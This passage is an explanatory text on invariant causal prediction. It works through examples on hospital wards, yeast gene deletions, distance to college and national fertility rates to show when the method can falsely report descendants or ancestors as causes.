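Suppose a whole environment changes the target's mechanism in the three-variable hospital model. The doses and thermometers are the same in both wards, but the variance of ε_Y is 2 in ward 2 instead of 1, perhaps because its patients differ more in their immunity.

| Predictors | Coefficients, ward 1 | Coefficients, ward 2 | Residual variance, ward 1 | Residual variance, ward 2 |
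|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none | 5 | 6 |
| {X₁} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {X₂} | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

No row matches across the wards, so with unlimited data every set fails and the method harmlessly reports nothing.

Peters and colleagues prove that this holds generally under faithfulness. In the causal graph, an intervention on the target Y adds an arrow from the environment directly to Y. Holding other variables fixed can't block this arrow, because it doesn't run through them. Y therefore depends on the environment whichever predictors we include, and no set is invariant. The same result covers other failures of the model, such as unmeasured common causes. In those cases some sets may still be invariant, but the variables common to all of them are at least ancestors of Y.

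The interventions in their simulations could also fall on the target itself, and the method still kept to its promised error rate.

### How a descendant can be reported as a cause

The proof assumes faithfulness, and without it the method can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose that patients in ward 2 have a more aggressive strain of the virus, which makes them sicker by an amount c at any given dose. The thermometers in that ward also read c too high. The equations in ward 2 are then

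- severity: Y = 2X₁ + c + ε_Y
- recorded temperature: X₂ = Y + c + ε₂

and the noise variances are all 1, as in ward 1.

In ward 1, the best prediction from both variables is X₁ + ½X₂, which is the average of 2X₁ and X₂. In ward 2, 2X₁ is too low by c on average, because dose carries no information about the new strain, and X₂ is too high by c, because the thermometers are biased. These errors cancel in the average, so the same rule works in ward 2 with the same intercept, coefficients and residual variance, and {X₁, X₂} passes.

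The other three sets fail. Average severity differs by c between the wards, both overall and at any given dose, which rules out ∅ and {X₁}. A prediction from temperature alone, fitted in ward 1, is too high by ⅔c in ward 2, which rules out {X₂}. Since {X₁, X₂} is the only set that passes, the method returns both dose and temperature as causes of severity, and adding more patients would only strengthen the statistical support for that result.

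If the thermometers read too high by d instead of c, the prediction in ward 2 is off by ½(d − c) on average, so {X₁, X₂} passes only if d equals c exactly. (With other noise variances, d would have to be some other exact multiple of c.) If the strain and the thermometers are unrelated, there is no reason to expect such a match.

In practice, though, the match doesn't have to be exact. If c is 1 and d is 0.9, the prediction in ward 2 is off by only 0.05, while the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.7. A few hundred patients per ward are enough to reject the other three sets, but the pooled test needs thousands to detect that {X₁, X₂} is not invariant. With sample sizes in between, the method will usually report temperature as a cause.

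Near misses can also occur without two changes that match by coincidence. In the example where only the variance of ε_Y doubled, {X₂} came very close to passing, with slopes and residual variances of 0.83 and 0.86. By a rough calculation, with 3,000 patients per ward and α = 0.05, either test would almost always reject ∅, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, but would accept {X₂} more than 80 percent of the time. The method would then report temperature as the only cause of severity. The goodness-of-fit cutoff of 0.1 would not stop most of these errors, because {X₂} fits well.

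So an intervention on the target is harmless only if the test has enough power to reject every wrong set. When the assumptions hold, a weak test only makes the method miss causes, but once the test has rejected the true parents, the method could include temperature among the causes it reports.

Sets like {X₂} are easier to reject if the environments also disturb the target's descendants. If the thermometers in ward 2 were also noisier, so that ε₂ had variance 4 there, the residual variance for {X₂} would be 0.83 in ward 1 and 2.4 in ward 2, and a small sample would be enough to reject the set.

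### When a few unknown environments touch the target

A researcher who knows which environments changed the target's mechanism can drop them, as Peters and colleagues dropped the deletion of the target gene. They also propose a remedy for a researcher who knows only that there are at most V such environments.

The remedy is to accept a set if it is invariant in some group of environments that leaves out at most V of them. Suppose there are ten wards, and at most one has vaccinated its patients, so V = 1. For each set of predictors, the researcher tests invariance across all ten wards and across each of the ten groups of nine, and rejects the set only if it fails all 11 tests. With V = 2 there would be 56 tests.

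The guarantee holds without correcting for the extra tests. One of the groups contains exactly the wards where the target's mechanism is unchanged, or at least nine such wards. The true parents are invariant in that group, so its test rejects them with probability at most α. They are rejected overall only if every group's test rejects them, so the probability of that is also at most α.

This remedy reduces power, since every set gets more chances to pass. If only one of the ten wards has unusual doses, severity does not differ among the other nine, so the empty set passes and the method reports nothing. Useful differences must therefore appear in more than V environments. With two environments and V = 1, a group can consist of a single environment, where every set passes trivially. The yeast study could not have used the remedy without first dividing its deletions into more environments.

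### Predicting a target whose mechanism changes

If the target's mechanism changes in most environments, it may be impossible to find the target's causes this way, but predicting the target can still be possible. Du and Xiang (2022) show how to do this in linear models in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*. Their approach requires the target to have at least one child, because the child carries information about how the target has changed.

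In the hospital, suppose that the effect of dose on severity is a instead of 2, and that a differs from ward to ward because of vaccination. The best prediction of severity from dose and temperature is ½aX₁ + ½X₂, which is no use in a new ward where a is unknown. But since temperature is severity plus noise, the temperature we should expect at a given dose is aX₁. The prediction can therefore be rewritten as

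½ × (temperature expected from dose) + ½ × (temperature recorded).

These weights are the same in every ward. In a new ward, the researcher can regress temperature on dose to get the expected temperature, without measuring anyone's severity.

The rule relies on the thermometers instead of the target. If the new ward's thermometers were biased, the rule's predictions would be wrong. Du and Xiang find the same in their example when an intervention shifts the child's average or changes its coefficients. A change in the variance of ε_Y also breaks the rule, because the best weights are then no longer one half each. A simpler prediction, the temperature expected from dose, would still work because it would still equal the severity expected from dose.

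*Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (Goddard, Du and Xiang, 2024) extends the idea to a target with two values, such as infected or not. Suppose that in every ward, uninfected people at a certain dose average 37 degrees and infected people at that dose average 39. If people at that dose in a new ward average 37.5 degrees, a quarter of them must be infected. This works no matter how dose and infection are related in the new ward, as long as infection affects temperature in the same way as before.

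Neither approach identifies the target's causes. Both also need at least one measured effect of the target whose own mechanism does not change, so they replace one invariance assumption with another.

### Later checks against real interventions

Meinshausen and colleagues returned to the yeast data with a stricter check, counting an effect only if the deletion pushed both the deleted gene and the target outside the range seen in the other samples. Only about 0.1 percent of the 9.1 million possible pairs meet this standard. They ran the method on many random subsamples of the data and ranked the pairs by how often it reported them. All of the top four pairs met the standard, as did seven of the top 20. Picking 25 pairs at random would find 0.03 such pairs on average.

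One of the top four pairs is YPL273W and YMR321C, from the start of this section. The other three are YMR104C and YMR103C; YCL040W and YCL042W; and YLL019C and YLL020C. Yeast genes are numbered in order along the chromosome, so the genes in each of these three pairs are neighbours or near neighbours.

That raises a doubt about what the deletions confirmed. Deleting a gene may directly disturb the gene beside it, whatever the activity of the deleted gene. Neighbouring genes may also be active together because they share a control region. In that case the method could wrongly report one as a cause of the other, and the deletion would seem to confirm this if it directly disturbed the second gene. It would then have changed the mechanism of the gene it was supposed to leave alone. This is only a possibility, but none of the four pairs appeared in the database of known yeast gene interactions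 that Meinshausen and colleagues consulted.

Versteeg and Mooij (2019), in *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data*, raise a different doubt, about how much of the success is due to invariance. They used a version of the data with 262 ordinary samples and again held out some of the deletions. Invariant causal prediction gave the best results among the top-ranked pairs. But reporting every gene that boosting selected, with no causal reasoning, also did very well for the first few hundred pairs.

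Versteeg and Mooij also tried a simpler causal method, which looks at one candidate at a time. It checks that the environment affects the candidate, that the candidate is related to the target, and that the target is unrelated to the environment once the candidate is known. This method did no better than guessing at finding the strongest effects until boosting was added, when it performed nearly as well as invariant causal prediction in less than a quarter of the computing time. They conclude that boosting explains a large part of the good performance. Testing for invariance still improved the highest-ranked predictions, which matter most to a biologist with time for only a few experiments.

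Researchers now often use the yeast deletions to test other causal methods. *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization* uses them as ground truth for groups of 50 genes. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) finds that a method with added tests on one more variable does as well as or better than the simpler method that Versteeg and Mooij studied.

Newer experiments use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disturb genes in single cells. *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* recommends such experiments for testing whether a predicted regulator changes its supposed targets. Results so far suggest that predicting these targets is hard. *VI-VS* presents a method that does not use invariance. The method looked for genes linked to each of ten chosen genes in undisturbed cells. About 70 percent of the links it reported were false when checked against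 the genes that changed after CRISPR disturbed the chosen gene, compared with 95 percent for ordinary regression.

Nobody knows the full list of true causes in a cell. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) avoid this problem in *The Causal Chambers* by building two small machines whose physics is well understood. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarising filters and several light sensors, all run by a computer that can change one setting at a time.

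They predicted the reading of the first light sensor using linear regressions with more and more predictors. The direct causes of the reading are the red, green and blue settings of the light source. The regression on these three settings had the most stable error when the computer changed other parts of the tunnel. Regressions that also used non-causal predictors were more accurate under the original conditions but got worse when an intervention affected those predictors. A model with no predictors, which always guessed the average reading, kept the same error until the computer changed the light source.

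All of this matches the theory's predictions, in a physical system where the experimenters could leave the target's mechanism alone. It supports the assumption that the relation between a target and its parents is stable, but Gamella and colleagues already knew the parents and did not run invariant causal prediction to find them. They tested three methods for recovering the whole causal graph. Two found the strong linear effects of the light source but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the filters. The third, applied to measurements over time from a wind tunnel, did about as well as guessing, even though it was designed for that kind of data.

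## College degrees and distance to college: environments without experiments, and unmeasured causes

The yeast biologists created their environments by deleting genes. Researchers can't assign teenagers different parents or test scores, so to study who gets a college degree they have to find environments in existing data. Peters and colleagues tried this with records that the economist Cecilia Rouse had analysed in 1995, covering 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools. The records include 13 attributes, among them gender, race, achievement test scores, family income and whether the parents graduated from college. The target is whether the pupil later got a bachelor's degree, which Peters and colleagues took to mean at least 16 years of education.

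The data also include each pupil's distance to the nearest four-year college. Pupils who lived closer than the median distance of 10 miles formed one environment, and those who lived at least 10 miles away formed the other. The method then looked for sets of attributes for which pupils with the same values had the same chance of getting a degree in both environments.

### Splitting recorded data

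Without a split, there is only one environment and the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues show that a researcher may create environments by splitting the data on any variable that the target does not affect. In a structural causal model without hidden common causes, a variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, which are its direct causes. So if we knew everything that directly causes a pupil to get a degree, learning the distance to college would not improve our forecast. The chance of a degree given its direct causes is therefore the same in any groups formed from distance.

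The researcher can therefore cut at 10 miles, at 30 miles or into five bands without losing the guarantee. Anyone who tries several cuts and combines the results has to lower α to allow for the extra attempts. Distance is a safe choice in one respect, because the pupils lived where they did before any of them could have had a degree.

Splitting the data by the target itself cannot work. One group would contain only graduates and the other none, so whatever the predictors, the probability of having a degree would be 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

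Splitting the data by a consequence of the target causes the same problem as dividing infected people into those in hospital and those at home. If graduates tend to earn more and we split the pupils by later income, then at any given test score a larger share of the high earners will be graduates. The test score then fails the invariance test even if it is the only cause of getting a degree.

The method can also return a false cause after such a split. Suppose a degree affects income only through occupation, and occupation is among the predictors. Among people with the same occupation, income carries no information about who has a degree, so {occupation} passes, and every set without occupation fails. The method therefore returns occupation as a cause of the degree, even though the occupation came later, and more data would make this result look stronger.

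### What the method found

Because the target has only two values, Peters and colleagues used their pooled test with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors. It rejected the empty set because the proportion of pupils who got degrees differed too much between the groups.

They then combined the results from all the accepted sets into 90 percent confidence intervals for the coefficients. Only two intervals excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

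A set that omits a predictor gives it a coefficient of zero, so these two predictors must appear in every accepted set. Of the 8,192 sets, 2,048 contain both, and the test accepted about three quarters of those. Such a large number is unsurprising given Patel's account of the invariant sets. The attributes describe the pupils before they could have earned a degree, so none of them is a descendant of the target. If the test score and the father's education were the target's only parents, all 2,048 sets would be invariant.

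Peters and colleagues call the effect of test scores plausible, but they could not check either result against an experiment. They offer the study only as an example of how someone might use the method.

### Distance as an instrument

Distance to college is a possible instrumental variable. An instrument changes a supposed cause, has no direct effect on the outcome and is unrelated to the outcome's unmeasured causes. Suppose a lottery decides which pupils get free tutoring. The winners score 10 points higher on average, and their graduation rate is 5 percentage points higher. If tutoring affects graduation only through the score, each extra point raises the chance of a degree by half a percentage point. Comparing high scorers with low scorers would mix this effect with the effect of ambition, which may raise both scores and graduation rates. The lottery avoids this because it is unrelated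 to ambition.

The usual way to do this calculation is two-stage least squares, which predicts the supposed cause from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on those predictions. Peters and colleagues list three limits of this method. The outcome must not affect the predictors, the instrument must change the predictor's average, and a single yes-or-no instrument can handle only one predictor.

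Invariant causal prediction can instead treat the instrument's two values as two environments. It can then consider many predictors at once, and it can use a change in a predictor's spread even if the average stays the same. A weak instrument, one that barely changes the predictors, can amplify bias in the conventional analysis, but in invariant causal prediction it leads to wide intervals and few reported causes.

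Peters and colleagues say that distance does not have to meet the usual conditions for an instrument, and only has to be independent of the noise in the target. That condition still fails if distance affects degrees directly and is not among the predictors, because its effect is then part of the noise. Adding distance to the predictors solves the problem in theory, but one group contains only distances under 10 miles and the other only distances of 10 miles or more. Because these ranges don't overlap, the comparison would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the regression curve.

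### Could distance affect degrees directly?

Distance to college probably does affect how much schooling people get. A pupil who lives near a college can study there without paying rent, and neither a test score nor a father's education measures that saving. Economists who study how schooling affects wages often use distance to college as an instrument for schooling, which makes sense only if distance changes how much schooling people get.

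A direct effect of distance would act like an intervention on the target, so under faithfulness and with unlimited data, the test would reject every set. The 1,565 accepted sets could mean that distance has no direct effect, or that the test was too weak to detect one. With roughly 2,400 pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference in graduation rates is between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a direct effect of one point.

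An undetected direct effect could lead to false claims, as it did in the hospital when the variance of severity changed. The possible errors are more limited here, because none of the predictors is an effect of the degree, so the method cannot mistake such an effect for a cause. It could still report as a cause an attribute that is only associated with the real causes, especially if some of those causes are missing from the data.

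### A hidden common cause

Ambition is an obvious candidate for a missing cause. Suppose the predictors are hours of tutoring, X₁, and test score, X₂. The target, Y, is now years of education, so that we can use linear regression. Ambition, H, affects both the score and the years of education, but nobody has measured it:

- tutoring: X₁ = ε₁
- test score: X₂ = X₁ + H + ε₂
- years of education: Y = X₂ + H + ε_Y

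Each variable is a deviation from its average, and H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. In group 2, tutoring has variance 4 instead of 1. Nothing else differs between the groups. The test score is the only measured parent of Y.

| Predictors | Coefficients, group 1 | Coefficients, group 2 | Residual variance, group 1 | Residual variance, group 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
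| ∅ | none | none | 7 | 10 | no |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| {X₂} | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.83 | no |
| {X₁, X₂} | −0.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |

The true parent, {X₂}, fails because its regression coefficient differs between the groups. One extra point on the test raises education by 1, but a high score is also a sign of ambition, which adds Cov(X₂, H)/Var(X₂) to the coefficient. This added term is 1/3 in group 1 and 1/6 in group 2, where tutoring explains more of the differences in scores and a high score is therefore weaker evidence of ambition. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, derive the same kind of bias for linear models with several parents and hidden variables. The bias depends on the covariances of the predictors, so it generally changes when the environment changes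 those covariances.

Tutoring alone passes because it is unrelated to ambition, so an extra hour raises education by 1 on average in both groups. With both predictors, subtracting tutoring from the score leaves H + ε₂, and half of this is the best guess at H. The prediction is X₂ + ½(X₂ − X₁), a formula that does not depend on how much tutoring varies.

The sets that pass are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so the method reports tutoring as a direct cause of education. This is wrong, and a larger sample would not correct it. Tutoring affects education only through the test score, so it is an ancestor rather than a parent, and its direct effect is zero. The coefficients give some warning, since tutoring has a coefficient of 1 in one accepted set and −0.5 in the other.

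This error depends on which variable the environments change. If tutoring varied equally in both groups but the noise in the test scores had variance 4 in group 2, all four sets would fail and the method would report nothing. It would also report nothing in the original example if nobody had recorded tutoring, because the only sets left would be ∅ and {X₂}.

### Why the mistake stops at ancestors

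Peters and colleagues' Proposition 5, which they proved for interventions on the target, also allows hidden variables anywhere in the causal graph. If faithfulness holds and nothing in the graph affects the environment, the variables common to all the invariant sets are ancestors of the target.

To see why, suppose an invariant set contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, and let W be one of these that does not affect any other variable in the set. Removing W keeps the set invariant. If it did not, removing W would open a path between the environment and Y, and W would lie on that path with at least one of the path's arrows pointing out of W.

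From that arrow onward, the arrows on the path cannot all point forward as far as Y, because W is not an ancestor of Y. They cannot all point forward as far as the environment either, because nothing affects it. So two arrows must meet head to head at some variable further along. Such a variable blocks the path unless the set contains it or one of its descendants. The variable and its descendants are all descendants of W, and we picked W so that the set contains none of those, so the path stays blocked.

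Repeating this step removes every variable that is not an ancestor and leaves an invariant set of ancestors. The intersection of all the invariant sets lies within that set, so it contains only ancestors. By the same argument as for the coverage guarantee, the probability that the method reports only ancestors is at least 1 − α.

For many purposes that is good enough. A school that wants more pupils to graduate needs to know whether tutoring helps, and may not care whether it helps directly. But the result holds only if at least one set is invariant. If none is, a weak test can still accept some sets, and the output is then no longer guaranteed to contain only ancestors.

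### When hidden causes do no harm

Ambition would be harmless if it affected only the test score and not years of education. The equation for Y would then be Y = X₂ + ε_Y, and {X₂} would pass, even if pupils in one group were more ambitious than those in the other.

If ambition instead affected only years of education, it would count as noise, provided its distribution was the same in both groups. The exact conditions, given in Proposition 4 of Peters and colleagues, are that no environment intervenes on the target, its hidden parents or those parents' ancestors, and that the hidden parents are statistically independent of the measured ones.

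A hidden variable that lies between a measured cause and the target is also harmless if no environment acts on it. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* proves that the measured cause then counts as a parent of the target. For example, if ambition played no part and nobody had recorded test scores, tutoring would count as a parent of education. "Direct cause" therefore always means direct relative to the measured variables.

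In the college study, the most doubtful of these conditions is that the environments do not affect the target's hidden causes. Parents who value education may choose to live near a college, so students who live near one may differ in ambition from those who live farther away. The test score could then look like a cause of getting a degree even if it isn't.

Suppose ambition H is the only cause of education, so that Y = H + ε_Y, and the test score measures ambition with noise of variance 0.25. Let average ambition be higher by δ in the group near a college. Average education then also differs by δ, so the empty set is not invariant. Regressing education on the score removes four fifths of this difference, because the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The remaining difference of 0.2δ means that {score} is not invariant either, but detecting it takes about 15 times as many pupils as rejecting the empty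 set. With a sample between those two sizes, the method will often report the score as a cause of education, although raising a pupil's score would change nothing. Proposition 5 does not prevent this error, because no set is invariant. The college results cannot rule it out, since a good test of ability or ambition would behave in the same way.

### A weaker hypothesis

The ordinary test rejects {X₂} in the tutoring example because regression finds the wrong coefficient. With the true coefficient of 1, the residual Y − X₂ is H + ε_Y, which has the same distribution in both groups, with variance 2. Regression does not produce this coefficient because the residual is correlated with the test score.

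Peters and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis for data with hidden causes. A set S passes if there are coefficients γ, equal to zero outside S, for which the residual Y − Xγ has the same distribution in every environment. The residual no longer has to be independent of the predictors in S. The true parents pass if the target Y is a linear function of them plus a term that depends only on hidden causes and noise, and if the environment is independent of both the hidden causes and the noise. The coverage guarantee then follows by the same proof as before.

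This weaker hypothesis also allows the target to affect its own causes. If education affected test scores, Y − X₂ would still equal H + ε_Y. The hypothesis therefore does not need the assumptions of no hidden common causes and no feedback, two of the five listed at the start.

The cost is that more sets pass. For any coefficients a on tutoring and b on the test score, the residual in our model is

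Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)ε₂ + ε_Y.

If only the variance of tutoring differs between the groups, this has the same distribution in both whenever a + b = 1. The set {X₁} passes with a = 1, {X₂} passes with b = 1, and {X₁, X₂} passes with any a and b that add up to 1. The intersection of these sets is empty, so the method no longer reports tutoring by mistake, but it doesn't find the test score either.

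The method can identify the test score as a cause only if the environments disturb the score directly. If ε₂ has a larger variance in group 2, the residual has the same distribution across groups only when b = 1, so every set that passes the invariance test contains X₂.

| Larger variance in group 2 | Reported by the ordinary test | Reported under the weaker hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| tutoring | {X₁} | nothing |
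| noise in test scores | nothing | {X₂} |
| both | nothing | {X₂} |

Peters and colleagues prove a general version of the last row. If the second environment adds independent random variation to the predictors, in every direction they can vary, a perfect test recovers exactly the true parents. Two-stage least squares could not do this with the same data, because the predictors' averages do not change.

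The other drawback is the amount of computation. Regression no longer finds the right coefficients, so the researcher has to search for them. Trying 20 values for each of 13 coefficients would mean testing about 80 quadrillion combinations. Peters and colleagues suggest such a grid search as a brute-force solution but acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

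### Later methods for hidden causes

Causal sufficiency is still a common assumption in theoretical work, although *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) calls it a significant restriction. Several recent methods do without it by assuming more about how the environments differ. Most of them avoid the grid search by comparing one feature of the residuals instead of the whole residual distribution.

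One approach subtracts the effect of the hidden causes. In the tutoring example, the covariance of test score and education rises from 4 in group 1 to 7 in group 2, while the variance of the test score rises from 3 to 6. Ambition contributes 1 to the covariance in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one covariance from the other. Dividing the increase in covariance by the increase in variance gives 3/3 = 1, the true effect of the score on education.

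*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes backShift, a 2015 method that uses such differences to estimate all the coefficients in a linear system. The method assumes that the hidden causes have the same influence in every environment. If the variance of ambition were also 2 instead of 1 in group 2, the covariance would rise by 5 and the variance of the score by 4, so the estimate would be 1.25.

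Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to choose predictors. They look for coefficients β that make the covariance of each predictor with Y − Xβ the same in every environment, while favouring accurate predictions and small sets of predictors. They assume a linear model in which the environments change only the noise variances of the measured predictors. In their simulations with two hidden variables, the method estimated the coefficients more accurately than two earlier methods designed for hidden causes. But this version gives only a best estimate. It lacks the limit on false causes that their test for data without hidden causes provides.

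*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) requires even less to stay constant, only the average squared residual across environments. Its method penalises the gap between the largest average squared residual in any environment and the mean over all environments, which pushes the coefficients toward values that fit every environment equally well. The method can find the causal coefficients without testing every subset of predictors, whereas the original method took over half an hour with 25 predictors in the paper's experiments.

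In return, they assume that the whole system is linear and that the environments differ only by perturbations added to the predictors. The perturbations must also be varied enough to leave a single solution. In the tutoring example, increasing the variances of both tutoring and the noise in test scores is enough. If one variance rose and the other fell, the changes could offset each other, and many wrong combinations of a and b would also give equal squared residuals.

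*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* uses changes in the predictors' averages instead of their variances. Its model for a single predictor is

Y = βX + K(X − μ) + noise,

where μ is the average of X in that environment. The coefficient K absorbs the influence of the hidden causes on differences between individuals within an environment, leaving β as the causal effect. In group 1 of the tutoring example, the regression slope of 1.33 would split into β = 1 and K = 0.33. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution for each coefficient and updates it with the data, and it includes a test of whether a predictor is a parent of the target.

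This approach requires the covariance between the predictors and the hidden influences on Y to be constant across environments. It also requires the vectors of predictor averages to point in as many independent directions as there are predictors, so the two groups in the college study could support at most two predictors. When the averages come close to breaking this condition, the prior has more influence on the answer. According to the paper, other Bayesian versions of invariant causal prediction from 2025, including the one by Madaleno and colleagues, still rely on the original invariance assumption.

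None of these four approaches would solve the problem of ambitious families moving closer to colleges. They allow ambition to affect both scores and education, but only if its influence is the same on both sides of the 10-mile line.

*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* combines a similar weak form of invariance with instruments for the predictors that may share a hidden cause with the target. In a simulated system with two targets, eight predictors, five hidden variables and 1,000 observations per environment, the method found the correct parents in 92 percent of 50 runs, compared with 18 percent for the version that ignores hidden common causes. When several sets of predictors pass, the method picks the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity instead of taking their intersection, so it lacks the original coverage guarantee.

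In the same paper, the researchers also hid a variable from real data, which record the amounts of 11 biochemical agents in cells under different treatments. With every agent available, the method that ignores hidden causes selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as parents of the two target proteins, P38 and Erk. After the researchers removed Jnk from the data, PKC and Akt no longer passed that method's test, but they passed the test that uses instruments (p = 0.55). The researchers chose four other agents as instruments for PKC, partly because a published network of the cell's signalling showed that these agents predict PKC well. They therefore needed to know a good deal about the causal graph already to make up for one missing variable.

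## Fertility rates across continents: when the statistical test is only approximately valid

The guarantee of invariant causal prediction requires a test that rejects the true parents with probability at most α. The yeast study based its test on linear regression and the college study on logistic regression, so both assumed a particular shape for the relation between the target and its causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues dropped this assumption when they applied the method to national fertility rates, but a valid test is much harder to find without it.

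A country's fertility rate is the average number of children per woman. It tends to be high where child mortality is high, incomes are low and few people live in cities, so all three predict it well. A government that wants to change the fertility rate needs to know which of the three affect it, and it can't find out by assigning child mortality rates to countries at random.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues started from a 1995 study by Adrian Raftery and two co-authors, which compared two explanations for the fall in Iran's fertility: economic growth, which took off in 1955, and the spread of new ideas, which mostly came in 1967 or later. Fertility was already falling measurably in 1959, too early for the second explanation. Raftery's team concluded that lower child mortality was the key variable and accounted for at least a quarter of the fall. They reasoned that a causal explanation must work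 in every period, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the same requirement to continents instead.

### Continents as environments

The data come from the United Nations, and each observation is one country in one year. The nine predictors are infant mortality (deaths before age one), under-five mortality, GDP per person, GDP growth, imports, exports, education spending, the female share of primary education and the urban share of the population. The environments are Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America and Oceania.

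A country's fertility rate does not affect which continent the country is in, so the target does not cause the environment. The method also requires that the continent influence fertility only through the nine predictors, which is more doubtful. Marriage customs and access to contraception differ between continents, and none of the predictors measures them. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed relevant variables, such as ideas about family size, and that their results depend on causal sufficiency. There may also be feedback from fertility to infant mortality, because closely spaced births are riskier for babies.

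### Defining sets

At α = 0.1, the test accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person

No predictor is in all three sets, so the method reports no causes. The two mortality rates are so highly correlated that either can replace the other, so neither is in the intersection.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues recover some of the lost information with defining sets, an idea from the statistics of multiple testing. A defining set is a group of predictors that has at least one member in every accepted set, and that loses this property if we remove any of its members. Here every defining set must include under-five mortality, because it is the only member of the first accepted set. Infant mortality belongs to both of the other accepted sets, so {infant mortality, under-five mortality} is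 a defining set. We get six more by replacing infant mortality with two predictors, one from imports and urban population and the other from education spending, exports and GDP per person.

A defining set is a minimal group for which Li and Goeman's bound is at least 1. Under the assumptions, every defining set therefore contains at least one parent with probability at least 1 − α, or 90 percent.

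The study therefore establishes, at the 90 percent level and under its assumptions, that infant mortality or under-five mortality is a direct cause of fertility. It does not establish which, or rule out economic causes. If the third accepted set is the true one, infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person all affect fertility directly. The other six defining sets have the same 90 percent guarantee, but a statement such as "under-five mortality, GDP per person or urban population is a cause" is less useful.

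Whether the cause is infant or under-five mortality may matter little for policy. Under-five deaths include infant deaths, so a programme that saves babies will usually lower both rates. Heinze-Deml and colleagues calculated what each accepted model predicts for Nigeria, starting from its 1993 figures. When they varied only one of the two rates, the models' predictions of the effect differed, since some models leave that rate out. When they raised both together, every accepted model predicted higher fertility.

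They also estimated how fertility in African countries in 2013 would differ if both rates were at the European average. For each country, they combined the confidence intervals from all the accepted models, which gives a guarantee of 1 − 2α, or 80 percent. Fertility would be lower in most countries. The exceptions typically already had child mortality close to European levels.

### Predicting a continent left out of the data

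To check these intervals, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and ran the method on the other five. They then used the accepted models to predict how much the logarithm of the fertility rate changed between 1973 and 2008 in each country on the missing continent. They compared these predictions with those from two alternatives. One used all nine predictors in a random forest, a flexible regression method that averages many decision trees. The other ignored the predictors and assumed that each country's fertility had changed by the average amount on the other continents.

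| Share of intervals that should contain the true change | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change elsewhere | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

At every confidence level, the intervals from invariant causal prediction contained the true change at least as often as they should have. The random forest's intervals were too narrow because they were calculated as if all nine predictors belong in the model, which left out the uncertainty about which ones do.

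Coverage alone is weak evidence, since wide intervals contain the truth more often. Invariant causal prediction produces wide intervals because it takes the union of the intervals from all its accepted models. Intervals based on the average change elsewhere also had exactly the coverage they should at the 95 percent level, without using any predictors.

The check therefore supports the claim that the intervals allow enough uncertainty for a new continent, but it can't show that child mortality affects fertility. Nobody intervened on child mortality in these data. If some unmeasured social change lowered both child mortality and fertility in the same way everywhere, a model based on child mortality would predict a new continent equally well.

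### What a linear test does with curved data

A linear test can reject the true parents if the relationship is curved, as when severity levels off at high doses. The method's output then depends on which other sets pass the test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give two examples.

In the first, X₁ causes X₂ and X₃, which are the only parents of Y:

- X₂ = √(3X₁ + noise)
- X₃ = √(2X₁ + noise)
- Y = X₂² − X₃² + noise

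The environments shift X₁. A linear regression of Y on its true parents, X₂ and X₃, does not fit the squared terms, so its coefficients differ between environments and the test rejects {X₂, X₃}. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = X₁ + noise, which is linear, so the test accepts {X₁}. The linear method therefore reports X₁, an ancestor of Y but not a parent.

The second example leads to a worse mistake. Now X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of both:

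- Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + ε_Y
- X₂ = ½X₁² − X₁ + Y + ε₂

The two equations give two estimates of Y from the predictors. The first equation gives X₁ + ½X₁², which is wrong by ε_Y. Rearranging the second gives X₂ − ½X₁² + X₁, which is wrong by ε₂. Since the two noise terms are Gaussian with equal variance, the best prediction is the average of the two estimates. The squared terms cancel, leaving X₁ + ½X₂.

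This prediction is linear and the same in every environment, so {X₁, X₂} passes the linear test. The true parent set {X₁} fails because the slope of the best line through X₁ + ½X₁² is 1 when X₁ averages 0 and 2 when it averages 1. With unlimited data, {X₁, X₂} is the only set that passes, so the method wrongly identifies X₂, an effect of Y, as one of its causes.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues had to tune the equations to make the squared terms cancel exactly, so real data are unlikely to match this example. In a small sample, though, an approximate cancellation could have the same result.

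### Why no test works for every distribution

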